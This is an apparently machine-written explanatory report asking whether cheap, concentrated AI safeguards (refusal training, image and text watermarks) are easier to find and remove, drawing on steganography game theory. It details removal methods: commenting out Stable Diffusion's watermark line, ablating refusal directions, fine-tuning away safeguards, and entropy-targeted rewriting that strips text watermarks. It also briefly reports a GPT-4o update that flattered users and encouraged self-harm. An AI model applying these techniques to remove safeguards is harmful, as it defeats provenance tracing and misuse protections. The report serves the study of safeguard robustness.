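# Do cheap, concentrated AI safeguards reveal where they are?

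## What it means for a safeguard to be cheap, concentrated and easy to find

AI safeguards are measures that developers add to a model or its output to prevent, trace or repair misuse. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, hiding a watermark in generated pictures, and making a model forget hazardous knowledge. Developers want the model to stay as useful as it was, and many safeguards manage this by changing very little, such as the first few words of an answer or a handful of layers in the network. But if a safeguard's whole effect depends on one small part, someone who finds that part may be able to remove the safeguard and keep everything else.

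An extreme case is *Stable Diffusion*, an image generator that the academic group CompVis published in 2022 with the companies Stability AI and Runway. Users downloaded the model and, separately, a script for making pictures with it. The script, not the model, stamped an invisible watermark on each finished image so that others could identify it as machine-made. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, point out that removing the watermark "amounts to commenting out a single line in the source code", which means marking the line so that the computer skips it. The pictures are just as good without that line. Meta, the researchers' employer, also described this way of removing the watermark in its announcement, *Stable Signature* (2023).

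The watermark has gone missing in practice, though not necessarily because of an attack. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators and found invisible watermarks in eight. Stability AI's own service had one, but many services built on models from Stability AI, or from Black Forest Labs, which uses the same watermarking library, showed no trace of it. Neither did the demonstration pages for three versions of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Software that loads the model without the original script may never run the watermarking step.

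### The parts of a language model

A safeguard trained into a language model is somewhere among the model's billions of numbers, not in its own line of code, and describing where requires some specific terms.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary and draws the next token from that distribution. The distribution's entropy measures how uncertain the choice is. It is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely and near zero when one token is almost certain. Text watermarks work by shifting the odds between acceptable tokens, so they are weak in computer code, where many tokens are almost certain.

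A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They belong to a stack of layers, often several dozen, that process the text one after another. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which is a list of typically thousands of numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Inside a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Layers also contain neurons, which are simpler. Each neuron converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a single number, its activation, which determines how strongly the neuron contributes to the residual stream.

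Researchers also talk about directions. If the residual stream holds 4,000 numbers, its state at any moment is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across those numbers. A single number then gives how far the point lies along that direction. A simple way to get a direction is to average the model's internal activity over each of two sets of inputs and subtract one average from the other. If the two sets are harmful and harmless requests, researchers call the result the refusal direction. To test what a head, a neuron or a direction does, they ablate it, which means switching it off, and see what changes.

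Whether a safeguard counts as concentrated can depend on the unit used to describe it. A single direction is a very small part of the space of directions, but it may draw on thousands of neurons, so the same safeguard can look narrow when described by directions and broad when described by neurons. It isn't settled which description is the natural one. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that neurons give descriptions just as sparse as those from tools trained to extract cleaner units. Researchers trained those tools because of the usual view that a model's concepts need not line up with individual neurons.

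Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. Developers use it to install many safeguards, and attackers use it to undo them. To measure how far such training has moved a model, researchers often use the KL divergence between the new distribution P over next tokens and the old distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all tokens x. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If the old model was evenly split between two words and the new one prefers the first by 90% to 10%, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. (The order matters: swapping P and Q gives a different figure.) Over a whole answer the expected divergences of the successive tokens add up. A total of 5.3 bits could therefore come from ten tokens that each changed by this much, or from a thousand tokens that each changed by a hundredth as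 much.

### Three meanings of cheap

A safeguard can be "cheap" because it barely lowers quality, needs little computing or needs little training data. Meta's replacement for the deletable watermark is cheap in all three ways. Fernandez and colleagues trained the mark into the decoder, the last part of the image generator, which turns its internal representation into pixels. The standard score for image quality did not get worse, and they report that even a trained eye can hardly see the difference. The training took one minute on a single graphics processor and used fewer than 500 images. By comparison, they put the cost of training Stable Diffusion itself at about $600,000.

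A safeguard that is cheap in one of these three senses is often not cheap in the others. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, notes that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, lowers accuracy, while formal verification of a model's behaviour requires a lot of computation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for removing hazardous material from training data that used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model but also removed many harmless documents.

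In this report's question, "cheap" means that the safeguard does little harm to the model's quality. A developer who wants to leave the rest of the model undisturbed has a reason to change as little of it as possible, and this is supposed to make the safeguard concentrated. The other two meanings of "cheap", a short training run and few examples, make this idea harder to test, because such training may also produce whatever small change works soonest. If a safeguard is cheap in all three senses and turns out to be concentrated, it is hard to know which kind of cheapness was responsible.

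Moving the watermark into the model's weights meant that people could no longer remove it by deleting a line of code. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) later removed it while keeping the quality of the images, as they report in *Stable Signature is Unstable*.

### Four claims

The worry that safeguards are fragile when they barely reduce a model's quality rests on four claims: such safeguards end up concentrated, concentration helps an attacker find them, finding them is what makes removal possible, and spreading them out helps protect them. Any of these can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

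Keeping a safeguard cheap does not necessarily make it concentrated. A thousand tiny changes can satisfy a limit on total change as well as ten large ones. Text watermarks, for instance, slightly shift the choice of a great many tokens. The Stable Diffusion watermark was both cheap and concentrated, but it is not evidence that one led to the other. Its designers could have preserved image quality with a mark inside the model, as Meta's researchers later did; they probably used a separate step in a script because it was the easiest thing to ship. Good evidence would show that pressure to preserve quality makes a safeguard more concentrated, ideally by training the same safeguard with more and with less of that pressure.

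A concentrated safeguard plausibly tends to be easier to find, but this depends on what the attacker can measure. Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads and its refusals depend on just one of them. Switching off the heads one at a time will find it within 1,000 trials. If either of two heads is enough on its own, switching off one head shows nothing, and there are 499,500 pairs to try. Attackers have better search methods than this, and they can detect a widely spread effect by averaging over many examples. A small part can also stay hidden for a long time if it matters only on inputs that nobody thinks to test. A backdoor, for example, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

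The third claim, that finding the safeguard is what makes removal possible, seems the most doubtful of the four. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, and whoever runs it doesn't need to know which weights carry the safeguard. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If that is right, knowing the location can only make removal quicker, require fewer resources or do less damage to the rest of the model. An informative test would therefore compare an attack that uses the location with one that doesn't, on the same model. A high success rate for the first attack alone is weak evidence that location mattered.

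Spreading a safeguard is easy to confuse with blurring it. A developer spreads a safeguard by training the model so that the safeguard's effect survives the loss of any small part. Blurring makes the trace that reveals the safeguard's location hard to measure, and may leave the safeguard as narrow as before. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) target the trace directly by training a model so that its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests overlaps along the direction an attacker would estimate. They also train the model to keep refusing, and argue that refusal must then depend on something that removing this direction does not affect. The safeguard could now be spread out, or it could have moved to another narrow place. Telling which happened would require a test of what the refusals now depend on.

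Casper and colleagues expect practical defences only to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous, so "helps" realistically means that an attacker needs more computing power or more examples, or has to accept more damage to the model. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack gets the behaviour that the safeguard should prevent. Brugere and colleagues warn that a model which answers with gibberish scores as safe, so they also measure whether its answers are coherent and relevant. If spreading a safeguard makes the model noticeably worse, the developer loses the cheapness that made the safeguard attractive.

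### Three attackers

How much this matters depends on the attacker. The weakest attacker sees only outputs, such as a picture on a website or a submitted essay. This attacker can crop the picture or reword the essay, which may damage a watermark, but cannot change the model that produced the output.

An attacker who can query the model chooses inputs and studies the outputs. Any customer of a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's computers, can do this. NIST reports that recent methods can fool an image classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries, and some methods of this kind work even when the model returns only its final label and no probabilities. The developer can respond by filtering inputs, limiting the number of requests, monitoring use and ultimately closing the account. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and researchers have used such services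 to remove safeguards without seeing the weights they were changing.

The strongest attacker has the model's weights. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, because its parameters are free to download, inspect and change. An attacker can then measure every neuron and direction and try ablations as often as they like, all offline. Casper and colleagues call it "trivial" for such a user to disable filters and other safeguards outside the model, such as Stable Diffusion's watermark. The developer also cannot repair a mistake after release. OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not recall copies people have already downloaded of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

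Security researchers also sort attackers by what they know. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about a system, including its training data, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what they can learn from queries, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. By these definitions, someone who has downloaded a model without its training data is a gray-box attacker, although many papers on open-weight models, including *INSEP*, call this access white-box.

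The classic reason to assume an attacker knows so much is Kerckhoffs's principle. One of the six rules for military ciphers that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883 was that a cipher should not depend on the secrecy of its design and should be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Only the key has to stay secret, and it is short and easy to replace. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "the enemy knows the system". Experience in machine learning supports the same assumption. NIST describes a series of published defences that looked sound against weak attackers and then broke under stronger ones, and recommends testing against attackers who know the defence and adapt to it.

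Kerckhoffs's principle fits some AI safeguards better than others. A text watermark can have a secret key, so its owner can publish the method and change the key if it leaks. Refusal training has no comparable key. The closest thing to a secret is the place in the weights where refusal happens, which works poorly as a key because everyone who downloads the model receives it and the developer cannot change it in copies already released. If a concentrated safeguard in an open-weight model is safe only until someone looks for it, it does not satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle. It may still delay attackers, and experiments can measure for how long.

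## Messages and marks hidden in images

Steganography is hiding a message inside something ordinary, such as a holiday photograph, so that nobody suspects it is there. The sender has much the same problem as the developer of a cheap safeguard. The hidden content must change the picture very little, and the obvious way to do this is to put it where changes affect the picture least. Researchers have settled by proof, at least for a simple model of a picture, whether that choice helps an opponent find the message.

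### Choosing where a change shows least

A digital greyscale picture stores the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Changing one of these numbers by 1 makes no visible difference, so a sender can hide a message in the numbers' last binary digits. The simplest method overwrites the last digit of randomly chosen pixels. An even number can then only stay the same or go up, while an odd number can only stay the same or go down. Simple statistics can detect this asymmetry. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) report in *A Comprehensive Survey of Digital Image Steganography and Steganalysis* that some techniques detect this kind of hiding even when only one pixel in 2,000 has changed, so making few and small changes is not enough to keep a message hidden.

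Moving the number up or down at random gets rid of the asymmetry, but the changes still leave traces in plain areas such as a clear sky. Neighbouring pixels there predict each other well, so a stray value stands out. In grass or gravel it doesn't. Content-adaptive steganography takes advantage of this difference, much as text watermarks do most of their work where a token's entropy is high. The sender first gives each pixel a cost, which is higher where a change would be easier to detect, and then uses a code that carries the message while keeping the total cost low. The recipient can read the message without knowing the costs. In one example that Luo and colleagues show, a message of 0.4 bits per pixel changed 7.65% of the pixels. In a picture of a million pixels, that would be 400,000 bits for about 76,500 changes. (Each change can carry several bits because the choice of which pixel to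 change is itself informative.)

The sender uses the picture's content to estimate how detectable a change at each position would be. The hidden message hardly alters that content, so an opponent who knows the method can compute nearly the same estimates from the finished picture. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Content-Adaptive Steganography* (2012), Schöttle and Böhme wrote that the rule for choosing pixels "leaks side information to the warden", meaning whoever inspects the pictures. Most adaptive schemes at the time used only the positions where changes were estimated to be least detectable, a strategy they called naive adaptive embedding. In 2004, Böhme and Andreas Westfeld had already found that an adaptive scheme published in 2002 was less secure than choosing positions at random once the opponent recalculated the estimates.

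### A game with two bits

Schöttle and Böhme modelled the contest as a game in which the sender changes one of two positions and the inspector can look at only one. If the sender always changes the position where a change is harder to detect, the inspector will always look there. The sender then does better by changing the other position, the inspector follows, and the sender moves back. No fixed choice is stable, so both players have to randomise.

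The following year, *Bitspotting*, by Johnson, Schöttle and colleagues, removed the restriction on the inspector's field of view, on which this result might seem to depend. In their game Alice, the sender, has a "picture" that in the simplest case consists of two independent bits, A and B. Bit A is 1 with probability f0 and bit B with probability f1. Both are above one half and f1 is larger, so A is less predictable and a change to it is harder to notice. To send a message, Alice flips exactly one of the two bits. Eve, the inspector, receives either an untouched pair or an altered one, with equal probability, and guesses which it is. She sees both bits, has unlimited computing power, and knows f0, f1 and how often Alice flips each bit, but not which bit Alice flipped this time.

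Suppose f0 = 0.7 and f1 = 0.8. The table shows the probability of each pair (A's value first) with no message and with a message under each of three strategies for Alice.

| Pair that Eve sees | No message | Alice always flips A | Alice flips A half the time | Alice flips A 84% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.224 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 01 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
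| 00 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.156 |
| Eve's error rate | | 30% | 31.5% | 33.2% |

An untouched pair is 11 with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If Alice always flips A, Eve sees 11 after a message only when the original pair was 01, which has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Eve's best guess on seeing 11 is therefore "no message", and the 0.24 is the part she gets wrong. For every pair she picks the likelier explanation, so her errors come from the smaller of the two numbers. Adding these up and halving the total, because messages are present half the time, gives:

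- always A: (0.24 + 0.06 + 0.24 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.60 / 2 = 30%
- even choice: (0.19 + 0.14 + 0.24 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.63 / 2 = 31.5%
- A 84% of the time: (0.224 + 0.14 + 0.24 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.664 / 2 = 33.2%

Here Alice does better by tossing a coin than by always using the less predictable bit, and a suitably biased coin is better still. Johnson and colleagues prove that her best probability of flipping A is

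f0(2f1 − 1) / (f0 + f1 − 1),

which in this example is 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.84.

The formula comes from the pair 10. If Alice always flips A, this pair is more common without a message (0.14) than with one (0.06), so it gives Eve useful evidence. Flipping B now and then makes 10 more common among the altered pairs, because 11 is the commonest original and flipping its second bit produces 10. When Alice flips A 84% of the time, the pair is equally likely with and without a message and Eve learns nothing from it. If Alice used B any more often, 10 would become evidence that a message is present. Writing a for the probability of flipping A, the balance is

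a(1 − f0)(1 − f1) + (1 − a)f0f1 = f0(1 − f1),

and solving for a gives the formula.

Eve uses what she knows about where Alice hides messages to weight the evidence from each bit. For each bit, she calculates how many times more likely its observed value would be if Alice had flipped it than if nobody had. She multiplies each ratio by the probability that Alice uses that bit, adds the results, and guesses "message" if the total is above 1. For the pair 10, the total is 0.84 × (0.3/0.7) + 0.16 × (0.8/0.2) = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the tie that Alice was aiming for. Schöttle, Laszka and colleagues (2013), in *A game-theoretic analysis of content-adaptive steganography with independent embedding*, find a similar rule when Alice flips each bit independently, and note that practical detectors also compare a weighted sum with a threshold.

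Eve also has to randomise. When she sees 10, she should guess "message" with probability (2f0 − 1) / (f0 + f1 − 1), which is 80% in the example. Her error rate is then 33.2% whichever bit Alice flips, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. Johnson and colleagues remark that all practical detectors are deterministic, which may make them slightly worse than they could be.

How much Alice gains depends on f0 and f1. Eve would err 50% of the time by guessing, so raising her error rate from 30% to 33.2% covers about a sixth of the remaining distance. With f0 = 0.55 and f1 = 0.9, the same formulas give a best strategy of flipping A about 98% of the time. Eve then errs 45.1% of the time, compared with 45.0% if Alice always flips A and 30% if she chooses evenly. Always flipping the place where a change is hardest to detect is never quite the best strategy in this game, but it can be very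 close, and spreading changes evenly can be much worse.

### Longer sequences and imperfect maps

A photograph has millions of positions, too many to solve the game by brute force. Even with five bits, Eve has more than four billion deterministic rules to choose from. In 2013 Johnson and colleagues conjectured that in longer sequences Alice should give every position some chance of being used.

Two years later, Johnson, Schöttle and colleagues (2015) proved a weaker result in *Adaptive Steganography and Steganalysis with Fixed-Size Embedding*. They show that always changing the least predictable bits, however many the message needs, cannot be a stable strategy for Alice. The proof requires two mild conditions: Eve must not be so sure in advance that she ignores the evidence, and her calculation must have no exact ties. If Alice never changes the most predictable bit, Eve's best rule ignores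 it, so Alice can move one of her changes there and Eve will catch fewer messages. This rules out complete concentration on the least predictable bits, but it doesn't establish how far Alice should spread her changes. Johnson and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that she should use every position, and the conjecture can fail when all positions are equally predictable.

In 2016, *Rethinking Optimal Embedding* proposed a rule for real pictures. Leading schemes at the time minimised the average total cost, Σ πᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is the cost of changing pixel i and πᵢ is the probability of changing it. The paper gives a theoretical result suggesting that the sender should minimise Σ πᵢ²cᵢ instead when the opponent knows the costs. Squaring the probability penalises predictable choices. Suppose the sender must change one of two pixels, with costs 1 and 3. Always changing the lower-cost pixel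 minimises the average cost. Under the squared rule, that choice scores 1, but changing the lower-cost pixel three quarters of the time scores 9/16 + 3/16 = 0.75, the minimum. In general, the squared rule makes each pixel's probability inversely proportional to its cost, and Schöttle and Böhme's original two-position game has a solution of the same form. In tests, informed detectors could exploit the average-cost method but not the squared one. However, the rule's value depends on the quality of the costs, which need a sound statistical basis.

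All of this assumes that the opponent can reconstruct the map of where changes are hardest to detect. In practice the opponent usually gets only an approximation, because the message has slightly changed the picture and the sender may have used information that the opponent lacks. Schöttle and Böhme (2016), in *Game Theory and Adaptive Steganography*, added an approximate map to their model. They prove that using only the hardest-to-detect positions is optimal only when the sender can hide the message perfectly anyway or when the opponent cannot recover the map at all. In the realistic case between these extremes, the best strategy lies between using only those positions and spreading the changes uniformly. Blurring the opponent's map can therefore partly substitute for spreading the changes, and if the map were completely blurred, the sender would have no reason to spread them.

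Experiments with real detectors support the same conclusion. In *Selection-channel-aware rich model for Steganalysis of digital images*, Denemark, Sedighi and colleagues (2014) gave a detector estimates of how likely each pixel was to have changed, and tested it on three of the best hiding schemes then available. Even imprecise estimates substantially improved detection. Schemes that adapted too strongly to the picture's content seemed more vulnerable than those that spread their changes more evenly, though the comparison covered only three schemes. Detectors given such estimates were for a time the most accurate, according to *Steganalysis Features for Content-Adaptive JPEG Steganography*. Neural networks that learn what to look for have since overtaken detectors with hand-designed features, as Luo and colleagues describe, and the best hiding schemes now also learn how detectable a change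 to each pixel would be.

When the sender can choose among whole pictures instead of pixels, concentrating the message is sometimes better than spreading it. Schöttle and Böhme cite Andrew Ker's 2007 analysis of a sender with many similar pictures and an opponent who examines them all together. Ker concluded that the sender should either spread the message as thinly as possible or concentrate it as much as possible.

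### Removing a mark without finding it

In the game, Eve only answers yes or no. She doesn't have to find the bit Alice flipped, and she can't change it back. The schemes that Luo and colleagues survey also assume that the opponent watches the pictures without altering them. If a picture is damaged on the way, the recipient may not be able to read the message.

Detecting a secret message defeats its purpose, but detecting a watermark on AI-generated images often doesn't, since the company may openly announce that all its images carry one. A watermark fails when someone removes it. The proofs about Alice and Eve therefore support the claim that concentration makes hidden content easier to find, but they don't show that finding it makes removal possible.

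A watermark can also be removed without being found. If it is stored in the last binary digits of a picture's brightness values, rounding every value down to an even number erases it completely and changes no pixel by more than one step in 255. This requires no key and no knowledge of which pixels carry the mark, or even whether there is one. More generally, if the designer can change some feature of a picture without anyone noticing, other people can change the same feature unnoticed and erase the mark. Ordinary file compression can do this by accident, because it saves space by discarding detail that people hardly see. The same reasoning applies to ownership marks in a network's weights, except that the changes must preserve the network's performance instead of a picture's appearance.

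This argument applies however concentrated the mark is. Rounding wipes out a mark in the last digit of every pixel, even though that mark is spread as widely as possible. The mark is vulnerable because nothing the viewer cares about depends on those digits.

*A secure, robust watermark for multimedia* (Cox, Kilian and colleagues, 1996) concluded that a watermark must sit in the perceptually significant components of a picture or recording to survive ordinary distortion and deliberate attack. In a picture, these are mostly the broad patterns of light and dark rather than the fine grain. An attacker who badly damages these patterns also ruins the picture. Adding the mark can ruin the picture in the same way, so a robust mark seems to require visible changes.

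Their solution, which they developed further in a 1997 journal article, was spread-spectrum watermarking. The name comes from a radio technique that spreads a signal over so many frequencies that each carries very little of it. The designer adds a tiny positive or negative amount to each of many significant components, following a secret pattern of signs. To check for the mark, the designer multiplies each component by its sign in the pattern and adds up the results. The mark's contributions are then all positive, so they accumulate, while everything else mostly cancels out.

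A simplified calculation shows why this works. If the mark shifts each of 10,000 components by a tenth of that component's normal random variation, no single component gives much sign of it. In the sum, however, the mark contributes 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 units, while the random variation typically contributes about √10,000 = 100, so the mark is ten times larger. If an attacker wiped out half of the components, the mark would still contribute 500 units against a random variation of about 71, a factor of seven.

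If the attacker adds random noise of the same size as the mark to every component, the random part of the sum rises only from 100 to about 100.5, so the mark is almost as clear as before. To hide it, the attacker would need noise many times larger than the mark, in the parts of the picture where noise is most visible. But someone who knew the pattern of signs could subtract the mark exactly, with changes no larger than those that put it there. Only someone with the key can remove a spread-spectrum mark with such small changes, so the designer can publish everything else about the method, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

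The two lines of research lead to partly conflicting advice. A sender who wants to avoid detection prefers noisy texture, where pixels are hard to predict, but much of that texture could change without viewers minding. To make a mark hard to remove, a designer prefers the parts of the image viewers care about, and has to use many of them because each can be changed only slightly. Even a well-placed mark resists only attackers who work on the finished image, not those who have the image generator's weights.

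## Watermarks in generated text

Text has far fewer places to hide a mark than a picture does. A chatbot's answer may contain only 200 tokens, and changing one of them may change what the answer means. Text watermarks hide the mark in the choice of how to continue a sentence, since a language model could usually have continued it in several ways and readers cannot tell why they are seeing one and not another.

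### The green list

The best-known design is the green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It requires no retraining. At each step of writing:

1. The language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which a standard formula would normally turn into a probability.
2. A program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to shuffle the vocabulary. A fixed share γ of the tokens, often half, becomes the green list for this step, and the rest becomes the red list.
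3. The program adds a constant δ to the score of every green token. This multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2.
4. The program draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

Anyone with the key can rebuild all the lists from the finished text, without running the language model, and count the green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the lists will use about γT green tokens in a text of T tokens. The detector calculates how many standard deviations the actual count G lies above that number:

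z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, a threshold that unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000. They tested the method on 200-token passages from a small language model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, which corresponds to a z of 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Longer texts are easier to detect because doubling the length multiplies z by about 1.4. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes the evidence as growing exponentially with length.

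### Why the mark sits in unpredictable words

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that bans red tokens altogether. Sixteen tokens are then enough for detection, because 16 green tokens out of 16 give z = 4. But if "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack", the model has to write something else, even though "Obama" almost always comes next. Under the softer rule, a nearly certain word usually remains the most likely choice even when all the alternatives get the bonus.

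The bonus δ therefore trades text quality against the number of tokens that carry the mark. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and the key makes one of them green, with either equally likely to be picked. The table compares an open choice, where each word has a probability of 50%, with a nearly settled one, where the probabilities are 99% and 1%.

| Bonus δ | Open choice: green word appears | Nearly settled choice: green word appears | Nearly settled choice: unlikely word appears |
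|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 88% | 53% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 30% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 50% |

With δ = 10, both positions carry the mark equally well, but the unlikely word appears half the time where the model was almost certain of another. With δ = 2, the text is nearly intact and almost all of the mark is in the open choice. This supports the claim that limiting how much a safeguard degrades the output makes it concentrated, since the mark falls on fewer tokens as the designer lowers δ to get better text.

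Some later watermarks leave the model's probabilities for each token unchanged, on average over possible keys. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe one such method in *TextSeal*, which draws each token using numbers computed from the key instead of random numbers. If only one token is possible, these numbers make no difference and there is nothing to detect. In their test, unmarked text scores one point per token on average, and they show that marked text scores at least 0.45 points more for every bit of entropy. SynthID, the watermark Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, also preserves the probabilities.

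Answers to maths problems and computer code contain few open choices, and *WaterMod* (2025) reports lower average entropy in both than in ordinary web text. Changing a near-certain token in code can also stop the program from working (*CATMark*, 2025). In *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) modelled low-entropy texts of 200 tokens and found that only 24 of the tokens were above the entropy cut-off an earlier detector used to choose which tokens to count. They calculated that the ordinary detector would miss about 84% of these texts, even with the detection threshold lowered to z = 2. Counting only the tokens above the cut-off reduces this to about 42%, and weighting every token by its entropy reduces it to about 33%.

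A detector that weights tokens in this way has to estimate how open each choice was, and it can use a different language model to do that. Sander and colleagues marked text from a model with 27 billion parameters and estimated the entropies with a related model of 0.8 billion. Without weights, about one unmarked text in 63,000 would score as high as the median marked text. This fell to one in 1.6 million with weights from the small model, and to one in 160 million with weights from the original model. The small model evidently found many of the open choices without the key. As in the steganography game, the content itself shows where hidden changes are likely to be.

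### What it helps an editor to know

Take a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, so that 100 would be green by chance. Suppose that 100 tokens were free to vary and 90 of these are green. The other 100 were practically forced, and 50 of them happen to be green. The total is 140, and

z = (140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 40 / 7.07 = 5.7.

If an editor without the key replaces 40 tokens, each replacement is green half the time. If the editor picks tokens at random, about 20 of them are forced, and their expected green count stays the same. The other 20 are free, and their green count falls from 18 to 10. The total falls to 132 and z to 4.5, so the detector still flags the text. If all 40 are free, their green count falls from 36 to 20. The total is then 124 and z is 3.4, below the threshold of 4.

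The same arithmetic gives the number of replacements that would bring z just below 4.

| What the editor knows | Green tokens lost per replacement | Replacements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 59 |
| Which tokens were free | 0.4 | 30 |
| The key, and so which tokens are green | 1 | 12 |

Keeping the key secret makes the watermark harder to remove, but it doesn't hide which tokens were free. Knowing which ones were free halves the work of removal here, because half of the tokens were. It would cut the work to a quarter if only a quarter had been free, and it wouldn't help if all of them had been. Knowing the watermark's location therefore helps most when the watermark is concentrated in a small share of the tokens.

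These figures assume that one green list applies throughout the text, a simplification that *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) proposed. In the original scheme, replacing a token also changes the list for the next one, so a single edit can weaken the watermark at both tokens. The paper proves that a fixed list is twice as robust to edits. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) states that, for high-entropy text, the number of edits needed grows in proportion to length. With 1,000 tokens in the same proportions as above, an editor would need 684 random replacements or 342 well-chosen ones.

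In *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) removed the watermarks of seven schemes with success rates between 98.8% and 100%. Their attack relied on knowing that watermarks favour high-entropy tokens, and needed no access to the key, the detector or the watermarked model. It cost $0.88 per million tokens.

But ordinary paraphrasing also removes many watermarks. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the same kinds of text without targeting, it removed the marks in 58.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the scheme, averaging about 80%. It succeeded every time against the original green-list watermark, so knowing the mark's location could not have raised the success rate there. Against the version with a fixed list, untargeted paraphrasing succeeded 63.9% of the time and the targeted attack 100%.

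This comparison is loose because different language models did the rewriting. Cheng and colleagues also ran a tighter test on the fixed-list scheme, in which only the way of choosing words differed. Depending on how much of the text was affected, random choice removed the mark in 52–82% of texts and informed choice in 80–100%. When both affected the same amount of text, informed choice did better by 14 to 28 percentage points. It also did about as well as random choice when it affected half as much text, the same ratio as in the worked example. The test used only 50 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but using the mark's location clearly made removal more reliable and less work, though an attacker who ignored it would often have succeeded anyway.

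### Spreading the mark into predictable text

One response would be to make more of the predictable tokens carry the mark. In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, that long texts can be watermarked even if only a constant share of their tokens have one bit of entropy, as much as a coin toss. Nobody without the key can feasibly tell the marked text from unmarked text. A recent review, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), is therefore too pessimistic when it calls low-entropy text "fundamentally unwatermarkable".

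The scheme hides a codeword, a string of bits that looks random but can be recognised by the detector even when many bits are wrong. A secret function assigns 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary. At each step, a program draws two candidate tokens from the model. If their bits differ, it outputs the one whose bit matches the next bit of the codeword. If their bits are the same, it outputs either one, which matches only by chance.

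If no token has a probability above one half, the two candidates are different tokens at least half the time. Different tokens have different bits half the time, so in at least a quarter of cases the program can pick the candidate whose bit matches the codeword. The output therefore matches the codeword with probability at least 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/2) = 5/8. If only a tenth of the tokens are chosen under this condition and the rest are forced, the overall rate could be as low as 51.25%.

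A mark this faint takes a lot of text to detect. Even a detector that had the codeword and counted matches would need 256 tokens to reach z = 4 at a match rate of 5/8, and 25,600 tokens at 51.25%. The scheme fully preserves the quality of the text, but this makes the mark harder to detect.

Mazor and colleagues prove that the watermark can survive when someone replaces just under half of the tokens at random positions. If an adversary chooses what to edit, they can guarantee survival only for a very small share of edits. That share is roughly proportional to the fourth power of the share of tokens that have a bit of entropy, so halving the share of such tokens cuts it about sixteenfold. The second guarantee also covers inserted and deleted tokens, so the two aren't quite comparable, but the gap between them is very large.

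Every watermark design also has a limit on how much editing it can withstand. If each token in a text is "Zero" or "One" with equal probability, an editor who changes up to half of the tokens can turn the text into any of about half of all possible sequences. A detector that recognised all of these as marked would also flag about half of all random, unmarked sequences.

Other work aims for smaller improvements. *TTMark* (2026) marks pairs of tokens instead of single ones, which raises z by a factor of about √2 in low-entropy text and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. An ordinary green-list mark would need twice as much text for the same gain. Developers can also layer several watermarks, but *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that each layer uses up some of the entropy that later layers need. Weaker layers leave more of it and can be easier to detect in combination.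 Designers can therefore use entropy more or less efficiently, but they cannot use more than is available without changing the model's probabilities.

### Marking meaning instead of words

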